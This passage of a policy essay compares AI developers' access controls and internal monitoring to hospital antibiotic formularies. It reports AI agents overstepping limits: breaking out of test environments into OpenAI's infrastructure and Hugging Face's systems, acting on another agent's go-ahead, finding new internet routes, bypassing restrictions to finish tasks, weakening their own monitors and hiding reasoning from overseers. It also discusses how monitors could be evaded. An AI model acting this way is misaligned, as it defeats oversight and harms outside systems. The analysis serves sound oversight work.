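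The two proposals also differ on who should decide. Differential access leaves the choice to developers, who know their models best but also sell them. Toh and Jain want an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to define the tiers and certify each system. They accept that thresholds set in law are coarse and slow to change. An independent body might avoid some of these problems, but it would still have to keep up with OpenAI, which released four cyber models between April and November 2026.

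Differential access also treats under-use as a danger. It calls for subsidising or recruiting important defenders, because a hospital or water company that never adopts the tools remains exposed to attackers who use them. Toh and Jain say less about this problem.

### Objections to gatekeeping

Critics of trusted access object that a private company shouldn't decide who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI largely agrees. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters in April. OpenAI aims to use objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and to automate the decisions over time. This works for the lower tiers, where the main task is verifying applicants' identities. But OpenAI still selected the first users of GPT-6 Cyber itself, and it has to rely more on judgement when a model is more dangerous.

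Smaller firms and poorer countries also complain that the usual signs of legitimacy favour established institutions. Carter and Butchello heard this concern from experts they interviewed, particularly about researchers in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a person to assess applicants because automated checks might miss a legitimate user in unusual circumstances, which conflicts with OpenAI's plan to automate assessment. Automated rules apply the same criteria to every applicant, but those criteria can exclude a whole group. A sensible compromise would be to approve the easy cases automatically and have a person review the refusals.

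Security conditions can exclude people as well. A university department may already have background checks and someone to run an insider-risk programme, while a three-person laboratory probably has neither. But access is easier to steal from a small team with poor security, so a developer can't simply waive the conditions.

Developers have responded by widening access and paying for some of it. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* reports that the 150 organisations added in June came from more than 15 countries, though Anthropic did not name them. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* says that in September the company committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services in the United States and abroad. OpenAI also offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine. These are substantial efforts, but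 the companies still choose who benefits, and Anthropic's expansion does not include most countries.

Partner schemes reach more organizations. A small company can hire a security firm that has access instead of applying for access and employing its own experts, but it then depends on that firm's prices and priorities.

The objection that may matter most in the long run is that an attacker refused by one company can turn to an unrestricted model, much as doctors turn to an unrestricted antibiotic. OpenAI and Anthropic both expect this to become easier. OpenAI predicted in February that many models with cyber capabilities, including ones that anyone can download, would soon be widely available. Anthropic said in June that cheap, fast models with powerful cyber capabilities were "around the corner", according to IDM.

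The developers reply that even a temporary restriction is worthwhile, because it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. There is some evidence for this. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, has released fixes for many of them. But a flaw remains dangerous until it is patched, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. If organisations patch slowly, they lose much of the head start.

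Toh and Jain would extend the head start by barring publication of the most capable models. Their rule would bind only developers in countries that adopted it. Where a comparable model is already available for download, a restriction mostly burdens honest users, and under differential access the developer would instead promote its model to defenders. A developer therefore has to keep checking what outsiders can already get, since a restriction that was justified when a model came out may not be a year later.

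## How AI developers control their own staff's use

Trusted access programmes control what outsiders can do with a model, but the developer's own staff use it first. Companies disclose less about this internal use than about their rules for customers. Most public information about it comes from survey answers, risk reports and a few outside reviews.

### Why internal use needs its own controls

AI developers never release some of their strongest models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the dangers of the models the company had by 15 July. According to a blog summary, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the most capable was Model 2, an internal model. Anthropic judged it slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, which some customers could use.

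*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt their companies can safely release their newest models. The sources said that unreleased models were far more powerful than public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than others to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how widely staff share this view.

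Keeping a model inside the company means fewer people could misuse it, but it leaves the company's own controls as the only ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for how it uses models itself.

Companies often use weaker safeguards internally. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models in the company's cybersecurity tests ran without the cyber safeguards that come with released models, and that this is standard.

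*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is little public evidence about how much access companies give internal models to company systems. Companies have a commercial reason to give them broad access, since a model that can run its own experiments does more useful work than one that needs a person to run them.

Staff can also alter a model in ways that customers usually can't. An employee who controls the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request) could tell the model to always act in that employee's interest. Some companies apparently let staff train their own versions of a model, and colleagues may reuse these versions without checking them. A restriction that names only the original model would not cover them.

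Anthropic considers misaligned models, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, less likely to cause catastrophic harm in external use than in internal use. Its reason, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, is that external use is probably smaller in volume and more conservative.

### Apollo Research's proposal for tiers

The existing proposal closest to a formulary for AI developers' staff comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. In it, Stix and colleagues recommend that each company adopt an internal usage policy specifying which employees and AI systems may use each advanced internal model, for what kinds of work and under what conditions.

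Before anyone used a model widely, the company would test it for dangerous capabilities and for scheming, which means pursuing misaligned goals while hiding them from the developer. An oversight board would then use the results to decide who gets access. Permissions would become narrower as models became more capable, whereas companies normally give a better tool to more people.

Access would depend on need. At a minimum, Stix and colleagues envisage two levels:

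- full access for selected staff and AI systems, such as security research teams, with security clearance for the people
- limited access or none for others, such as product and sales teams

Developers could require staff to complete training before getting access. Staff would also agree to terms of use, much as customers do, and those with access would prepare for incidents.

The policy would treat an AI system as a user with its own identity and permissions, because one agent can call on another. If an employee with limited access can give a task to an agent with full access, the limit does very little to restrict what they can do. The company must therefore check the permissions of whoever started the task as well as those of the agent carrying it out.

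Stix and colleagues suggest several technical controls, including authorizations that expire, limits on how fast someone can send requests, detailed logs and separate networks. For stronger protection, a company could require two people to act together, as is done with nuclear weapons, and could set usage limits modelled on the handling of controlled substances. They also suggest capping the share of critical code that an internal model may write on its own, and requiring strict review and approval before anyone uses that code.

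The oversight board would review usage every day and audit permissions regularly, particularly after a near miss. Software could alert the board to unusual use and lock out anyone who broke the rules.

Stix and colleagues call the scheme a first prototype and leave it to later research to decide how much security each level of capability requires. The two levels of access sort people largely by team. A cleared security researcher needs a model that can attack networks for some tasks, but not for all of them. To control which tasks the researcher uses it for, a company would have to write down the permitted purposes and check requests against them.

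Stix and colleagues acknowledge that if only a few teams can use a model, fewer colleagues know what it can do or would notice someone abusing it. If only the company's leaders can use it, there may be almost no oversight, especially where staff have signed strict confidentiality agreements. A strict need-to-know rule could therefore make it easier for a small group to use a powerful model to gain power undetected, which is one of the dangers the proposal is meant to prevent.

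They would let more people know what the model can do than can operate it, and have the company share its test results and access rules with a government agency. The board could consist of outsiders or officials. This would help, but a board of the company's own executives would do little to prevent those executives from misusing the model.

### What companies say they require

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades and surveys AI companies. On internal use, the survey lists several safeguards, and companies tick those they require before deploying a frontier model broadly among their staff. The table shows how many companies ticked each safeguard in the late-2025 survey and in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July.

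| Safeguard for broad internal use | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections against misuse while the model runs | 1 | 1 |
| Helpful-only models only for staff who apply with a research need, for a limited time | 2 | 0 |
| Logs of all use, kept for at least 30 days | 1 | 1 |
| Analysis of all use for abnormal activity | 0 | 1 |
| Live monitoring that edits or replaces suspicious outputs | 0 | 1 |

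The second safeguard closely resembles a grant, since it requires an application, a reason and an end date. Two companies told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that they required it. Neither answer shows who approves applications, how many are refused or what happens after the end date.

Only one company ticked any boxes in July 2026, and it may not have been one of the two that had earlier claimed the rule, so the fall from two to none does not mean that anyone dropped it. That company claimed all the other safeguards on the list. It may let more staff use helpful-only models, or it may restrict their use in a way the question didn't cover, such as giving a small team permanent access.

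OpenAI answered in its own words both times. In late 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that any model at the Critical level of its safety framework would need additional safeguards during development, even if nobody outside the company ever used it. It had no such model then, but by November 2026 it had rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical. In the July survey, it had already said that internal deployment becomes a meaningful source of risk once a model reaches the lower High level for cybersecurity, since a skilled and autonomous model might copy itself out of the company or sabotage research.

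In both surveys, OpenAI also reported that outside safety testers finished their work only after broad internal deployment. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. Among the other companies surveyed in late 2025, one reported having no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, while another reported requiring the same effort as for a public release.

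These are the companies' own descriptions, and nobody audited them for the survey. They also concern broad deployment. A small team developing or testing a model may work under different rules and is likely to have the model earlier and with fewer safeguards.

### How OpenAI watches its coding agents

OpenAI's most detailed public account of how it controls staff use concerns agents that write code. A second model, also among its most capable, reviews each agent's full conversation, written reasoning and tool use, and alerts the company to actions that may go against the user's intentions or break internal security rules. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the system covers all standard internal deployments of coding agents.

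This is a considerable change from early 2025, when Stix and colleagues cited evidence that AI companies were not monitoring internal use at all. OpenAI describes a system that raises alerts quickly, but somebody still has to respond before the agent does serious damage. The word "standard" also may not cover experiments and safety tests, which can involve unusual set-ups. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were in a test environment.

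OpenAI's monitor looks mainly for agents that depart from what their users want, but an agent that obeys a staff member's harmful request is doing what its user wants. The monitor could catch such a request only if a security or compliance policy covered it. A written list of permitted purposes would give the monitor something to compare the request with.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, has tested some of these systems. In October 2026 it said that a pilot exercise to stress-test OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Such exercises are meant to find weaknesses, so the result is a reason to repeat the test after OpenAI has fixed them, more than a judgment on the company.

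### METR's study of four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the companies, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR had access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It found that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

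Monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour at these companies, but its quality varied and it could be disabled or fooled. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. METR nonetheless concluded that this would be very hard for the models of the time. The researcher planned the work in private notes, whereas a model has to do much of its planning in written reasoning that the monitors can read. Monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

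That reassurance applies to models, but an employee can plan in private, as the researcher did. The exercise therefore suggests that a technically skilled employee might have been able to evade the same monitors.

The reassurance about models may also be out of date. In November, sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or inventing a cover story for the monitors. If so, monitors have to rely more on an agent's actions, such as opening files and running commands. Actions are harder to fake, but they may reveal a plan only once it is under way.

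### Anthropic's monitoring and METR's judgement of it

Anthropic says it conducts a review before deploying a model internally, and that automated systems later examine records of internal use. It also describes controls that can block an action, including sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach), reviews of proposed code changes, and software that stops certain requests.

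*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out Anthropic's four-step case that monitoring would prevent a catastrophe. A model that tried to cause harm would probably try many times. Monitoring would cover many of those attempts. Anthropic would probably detect at least one of them, and would then probably stop the harm. The argument applies to harm that the company could still reverse after finding it.

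Repeated attempts do make detection much more likely, at least in theory. If monitors cover a share c of internal use and catch a share d of the harmful attempts they see, the chance of catching at least one of n attempts is:

1 − (1 − cd)ⁿ

Suppose a developer's monitoring covers 80% of staff use and detects half of the attempted misuse within that share. Each attempt then has a 40% chance of detection, and the chance of detecting at least one of five attempts is about 92%.

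But this formula holds only if attempts fall at random across monitored and unmonitored use. A model that could identify the unmonitored 20% of use could make every attempt there, with no chance of detection. Some hospital doctors seem to have done something similar by waiting until the approval desk closed. Anthropic's argument therefore depends heavily on its separate claim that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight in secret.

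Anthropic's monitoring has had gaps. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the lapses covered in the August report include one in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources while nobody monitored them.

Anthropic also considers whether a person might deliberately make a model misaligned. It rates the risk as low because evading its monitoring would be difficult and few people would have a motive. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds this unsatisfying, with some justification. Hospitals can't assume that staff have no motive to break a rule, and a person who has a grievance or is being paid by someone abroad might have a strong one.

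In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low as of July. But they attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They did not think the report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

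They also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, so outsiders can't check the judgement. The finding matters because the models' limited abilities have provided a margin of safety that will shrink as the models improve, and safety will then depend more on monitoring.

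Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers did not have the fuller access that Anthropic announced for evaluators that month, and they expect different terms in future.

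### What the law requires

Many AI laws regulate what a company "deploys", and it is not always clear whether that includes use by the company's own staff. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids the problem by explicitly covering internal use. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic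 risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The law doesn't specify who may use a model or for what. A company that gave every employee a helpful-only model could probably comply if its framework truthfully explained how it managed the resulting risk. The duties also concern catastrophes, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who used an internal model to break into one company's network would usually cause far less harm than that.

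New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Neither law requires a company to get permission before its staff start using a new model.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must limit access to the weights of their most capable unreleased models to authorised people, and run background checks on staff who could obtain the weights. These rules protect mainly against theft. Staff can use a model through an internal chat window without access to its weights, so a company could guard the weights strictly and still let most of its staff use the model.

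The EU's AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. It is therefore debatable how far the Act covers a model that staff use every day but outsiders cannot buy. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the EU's AI Office does have powers to demand information and evaluate models.

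### The June 2026 directive on foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, wherever they were. The order covered "foreign national Anthropic employees". Anthropic had launched Fable 5, its Mythos-class model for general use, three days earlier.

According to RUSI, the government cited concern for technologies essential to national security. The government and Anthropic also disagreed about a suspected flaw that might let adversaries bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic responded to the order by suspending access for all customers, including Americans, because complying person by person would have been difficult. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's latest Sol model.

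Anthropic's response shows how much a restriction depends on records about users. An employer normally knows its workers' nationality from hiring them, but a company with many customers may know little more than their names and payment cards. Those customers may also share accounts or build the model into products for other people. If the company cannot quickly separate foreign users from American ones, it can comply only by turning everyone away.

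The order was easier to apply to staff, but it was poorly matched to the stated danger. If the model had a flaw that adversaries could exploit, the people best placed to fix it might include foreign nationals on Anthropic's safety and security teams. Apollo's proposal could give them full access because they are trained and need the model for their work. The order excluded them solely because of their nationality, while an American employee with no need for the model could keep using it.

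Nationality can be a reasonable condition when a government fears espionage, and the government may have had information that it couldn't publish. But the order made no exceptions based on need. RUSI objects more generally that companies and governments are setting tiers of access without agreed criteria, and asks what recourse people have if they are denied access.

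## Where the hospital comparison holds and fails

The case for giving an AI developer a formulary assumes that the company resembles a hospital in certain ways. It has six premises:

1. The gatekeeper can check a stated purpose against evidence that the requester did not create.
2. The requester answers for any misuse.
3. The gatekeeper is independent of the people who want the capability.
4. Review keeps pace with requests and with use.
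5. One wrong approval does limited harm, and someone notices the harm in time to respond.
6. Few substitutes are as dangerous as the restricted item and less closely controlled.

If all six premises are true, a developer can expect its restrictions to work about as well as a hospital's. None is fully true of hospitals; for example, callers often give approvers inaccurate details. The fair test is therefore whether each premise is about as true of an AI company as of a hospital.

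The premises also support different parts of the system. If nobody can check purposes, a list of permitted purposes achieves little, but an expiry date still works. A developer that fails one test may need to change only one part of the design.

### 1. The gatekeeper can check the purpose

A specialist who doubts a doctor's account of a patient can check the record, which includes a laboratory's identification of the bacteria and a nurse's temperature readings. Neither the laboratory nor the nurse had a reason to want the drug. But an AI researcher who asks for a helpful-only model, to test its defences against weapons questions, may have written the only document that describes the project. Reading the researcher's prompts may not settle the matter either, because a researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a weapon has to ask the same question as someone who wants the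 answer.

A company can ask for evidence beyond the request itself. A real project usually has a manager, a computing budget and colleagues who know about it. This evidence is weaker than a blood culture because the whole team may want the capability, but it is harder to fake than some of what hospitals accept, such as the written indications in Oklahoma City.

The company can also compare the purpose of a grant with how the person later uses it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on its researchers' use of coding agents, sorts that use into phases of research, such as designing experiments, building code and running tests. OpenAI did this to measure productivity, but a similar method could flag a grant for safety testing that someone was using mainly to write infrastructure code. Categories this broad would not distinguish a weapons-related safety test from a search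 for weapons instructions.

Asking for the scope of the work as well as the reason for it gives a gatekeeper more to check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company now has two requests for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Every prompt should state which targets and actions are in scope, and a monitor should have the same information. The monitor can then detect a connection to a computer outside that scope, even though it can't establish that the researcher means well.

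Tiered authorization works better for actions than for information. If a dishonest researcher wants only an answer to a question, the answer may be within the declared scope, and the researcher has it as soon as the model replies.

An agent's purpose is easier to check than a person's, because somebody usually had to write down its task. It is harder to check whether the agent keeps to that task.

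### 2. The requester answers for misuse

A doctor who lies to get a drug can lose both a job and the licence needed to work at any other hospital. An AI researcher has no such licence, so a company that dismisses one for misuse can't stop a rival from hiring that person. The threat of dismissal or prosecution is still serious, and probably enough to deter most employees. Even in medicine, those with the power to punish doctors don't always use it, as the fentanyl programme showed.

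Unlike hospital prescribers, agents have no job or licence to lose. In 2026, two developers disclosed cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in the company's internal security tests that July broke into parts of its research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites and systems, with minimal real-world impact.

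No person directed the July break-in, so a check on the honesty of staff would not have prevented it. Both companies trace much of the behaviour to persistence. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, in most of the October cases Claude bypassed a restriction because it could not finish the task as given. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

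Doctors also get around restrictions to treat a patient. But most limit how far they go, partly because they know the consequences they could face. An AI agent's limits have to come from its training and the software around it.

The July incident also showed that agents can be wrong about who may give permission. One agent wrote in its reasoning that an action was unauthorised and held back, but went ahead after another agent sent it a message to go. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but a formulary for agents would need more than that. The grant should be a software setting that no agent can alter, so that a message from one agent cannot change what another can reach.

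The employee who starts an agent could count as the requester and be held responsible for what it does, much as a senior doctor answers for a trainee's orders. This gives the employee a reason to choose narrow permissions, and it works reasonably well for one agent on one task. But someone running dozens of agents can't follow them all, and blaming that person afterwards doesn't stop an agent in the middle of a task.

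Developers can also change how the requester behaves, which hospitals can't do with doctors. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Such a correction reaches every copy of the model at once. An undetected fault also affects every copy, whereas bad habits vary from doctor to doctor.

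Clearer instructions should help too. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks some of its October cases might not have happened if the prompts had specified the permitted targets and actions. But staff give agents vague tasks every day, and a developer can't rely on every prompt being precise.

### 3. The gatekeeper is independent

Hospitals and AI developers have opposite financial incentives when deciding whether to restrict access. A hospital usually saves money by refusing an expensive drug, as Oklahoma City's did, but a developer that refuses a researcher a powerful model slows its own research. Researchers will also resist the restrictions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's November report, reports that the median OpenAI researcher, when asked a hypothetical question, would give up 30% of their team's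 computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the most advanced coding agents.

An AI developer is both the hospital and the drug company. Hospital committees have rules to limit drug companies' influence, but everyone who could sit on a developer's equivalent committee works for the company whose product is under review, and many may own shares in it.

It also matters who can overrule the gatekeeper. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the risks of its models. The institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. If executives can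 change company-wide pledges, they could presumably change formulary entries too.

Hospital committees are not fully independent either. UCSF's committee sends its recommendations to an executive board, and most members of a hospital's committee work there. But American hospitals need the committee for accreditation, so executives can't simply abolish it. Its doctors also have professional duties and careers that don't depend on how much of a drug the hospital uses.

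AI companies have sometimes made large sacrifices for safety. OpenAI paused one kind of training on the models it intended to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic began a security drive in April, before the summer's incidents, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These decisions show that leaders can put safety first, but not that safety staff could have forced them to.

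For an ordinary request, the reviewer mainly needs to be independent of the requester. A security specialist who reports to a different manager can refuse a researcher without much fear, and a company can arrange this quickly. A separate manager offers less protection when the request comes from an executive. Stix and colleagues propose that both a board and a dedicated team supervise internal use, but a second body adds little if the same executives can overrule both. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. These inspectors don't need the plant manager's approval to report a problem.

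### 4. Review keeps pace

Ohio State's stewardship team recorded 328 requests for doripenem in seven months, or about three every two days, which is few enough for a specialist to consider each one. Agents at an AI company take far more actions than any person could read, and the number is growing quickly.

OpenAI's November report, as cited by EconoTimes, values agent use at the prices customers pay. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent use a day, up 62% from September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, up 105%. The company's earlier report put these figures at a little over $600 and $7,000 in mid-August. Emberson reaches a similar estimate of the recent trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

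These figures measure spending, which rose partly because researchers chose more expensive models. The trend is still a problem for any team of human reviewers. If a team can read a tenth of all agent activity and that activity doubles every month, the same team would be reading about 0.16% of it after six months.

The staff who start the agents are also doing less of the checking. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. Whatever the cause, agents are finishing more work without anyone stepping in, so people have fewer chances to notice a problem. Across OpenAI's research organisation, agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday in mid-August.

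By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models learn, faster than it could vet them. Software flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to rule on each flag, and problems began to accumulate faster than the company could fix them. Anthropic also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms. In April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. These reviewers were judging training tasks, not requests for access, but a team handling alerts about staff use would face the same pressure to clear the queue.

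Communication is a difficulty as well as speed. An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' unauthorised behaviour in late May. The people who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was, and the alert that led to the full investigation came on 19 July. More reviewers would not have helped much if the warning never reached someone who understood it and could stop the tests.

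A formulary reduces the gatekeeper's workload in one respect, because the gatekeeper approves each project once rather than approving every action within it. The number of project requests could well be manageable. A company of a few thousand people might have a few dozen a week, perhaps fewer if the formulary covers only the most dangerous capabilities.

Software still needs to monitor use within each grant, and there needs to be a rule for what happens when no human responds in time. Under OpenAI's rule, when its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Western Health's software similarly blocks an unapproved antibiotic at 72 hours. In both systems, a slow reviewer causes a delay instead of an unchecked risk. The drawback is that a false alarm can interrupt good work, and if that happens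 often, staff will want the threshold raised.

### 5. Harm is limited and visible

At first, a wrong dose of an antibiotic affects one patient, whom nurses and doctors are already watching. Hospitals that allow the first dose without prior approval rely on this.

A developer can't count on the same protection. Nobody can recall a model once an outsider has copied it, and one attack on widely used software can reach thousands of organisations. The harm may also be hard to see from inside the company. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

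Antibiotic resistance, like AI misuse, harms people the approver never sees, but resistance builds up over many courses of treatment. One mistaken approval at a hospital therefore does very little harm, while one at an AI company could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters for the free first dose. Let p be the share of requests that a gatekeeper would rightly refuse, H the average harm that such a requester does before a later review, and D the cost of making an honest requester wait. Allowing the first use without approval is worthwhile only if:

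pH < (1 − p)D

Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad, and waiting costs each honest researcher $1,000 of lost work. The company should then allow the first use only if it expects a bad requester to do less than about $1 million of damage before the review. Allowing it may be reasonable for a small helpful-only model on a closed network, but not for a model that can break into other companies' systems and has access to the internet.

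Delays also do less harm in research than in medicine. A patient with sepsis may die overnight, but most experiments can be postponed until morning. The main exception is a security team dealing with an attack in progress. A company can approve that team in advance, much as Vanderbilt exempts drugs in its pre-approved order sets.

Developers can try to limit the harm by running the model in a sealed environment. This is a good idea, but in July OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that the company had tested. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and with no internet access. Allowing a first use without prior authorization could be reasonable in an environment that has recently passed such a test, though a test with an older model would be less reassuring.

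### 6. Few dangerous substitutes

OpenAI has unusually good data on what its researchers do when it restricts a model. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, its new model, might have critical cyber capabilities, and the company confined it to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training and experiments that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

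By those figures, the total fell by only about 2%. The other models started with about three times Astra's share, so a modest percentage rise in their use could offset most of a large fall in Astra's. A hospital that tracked only the use of its restricted drug would likewise miss a shift to other drugs.

Whether the shift was harmful depends on which models researchers turned to. If those models lacked Astra's dangerous abilities, the restriction worked as intended, much as a hospital restriction does when it moves patients from a broad-spectrum antibiotic to a narrow one. Researchers could keep working, and the riskiest model ran only in secure settings. Some of the change may have had nothing to do with dangerous abilities, since the data show computing power that would otherwise have been idle, not what anyone wanted to use it for.

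Moving to another model is harmful when that model is nearly as capable and less closely watched. In July an unreleased research model did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released, also took part. A rule that named only the research model would not have covered those agents. OpenAI's new monitoring rule avoids this mistake by covering every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in evaluations or in one common kind of training.

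A developer can see substitution among its internal models more easily than a hospital can see it among drugs, because every internal model runs on computers the developer controls. It has much less control over a model that an employee downloads at home. As downloadable models approach the capability of internal ones, restricting an internal model will do less to keep a determined employee from getting the same capability elsewhere, though it will still protect the company's code and systems from a model running inside them.

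### What a developer can do that a hospital can't

A company can review almost everything its models did, whereas a stewardship team that wanted to check a few hundred prescriptions had to read the charts by hand. While investigating its own incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Software picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

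Complete logs are useful only if somebody searches the right ones. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a group it should have included. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August.

Software can also check each action before it happens, whereas a pharmacist usually reviews an order once, before nurses give the doses. Anthropic has a program that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such checks make up for much of the accountability that agents lack.

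The monitoring has to cover the risky work, though. OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents did not cover the tests in which the July incident began. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic had a similar gap, since it mostly reviewed evaluations by sampling transcripts afterwards. Both companies had watched routine work more closely than tests of dangerous abilities, whereas a hospital watches restricted drugs more closely than ordinary ones.

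Agents can also interfere with the systems that monitor them. EconoTimes, citing an incident report from October, writes that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. Maintainers of a monitoring system therefore shouldn't let the agents it monitors change its code without independent review.

Finally, a company can withdraw access to an AI capability in seconds, but that doesn't erase what a user has already copied or learned. Similarly, a hospital can cancel the remaining doses of a drug but can't take back the ones a patient has had. A capable agent may also find a way around the restriction. OpenAI cut off its agents' unauthorised access in early July, and by 8 July they had found another way to the internet. The company later locked down the model itself, which is more reliable.

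Companies can reduce the need for emergency revocation by limiting standing access. In a security drive, Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Temporary access that someone must renew works like a hospital's expiring approvals, but software can end it on time without a nurse or pharmacist having to notice the date.

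### Staff, agents and senior insiders

The premises hold better for some requesters than for others. Senior insiders here include executives and anyone else who can change the rules, the logs or the monitoring.

| Premise | Ordinary staff | Agents | Senior insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose can be checked | Partly | Mostly, from the written task | Rarely, if they approve their own projects |
| Requester is accountable | Yes | No, only the person in charge | In law, but weakly inside the company |
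| Gatekeeper is independent | Yes, if from another team | Only if agents can't alter it | No |
| Review keeps pace | Yes for requests | Only with automated review | Yes, but reviewers may report to them |
| Harm is limited and visible | Only in tested isolation | Only in tested isolation | No, because their access is broad |
| Few dangerous substitutes | Partly | Mostly, if isolation holds | No, they can authorise one |

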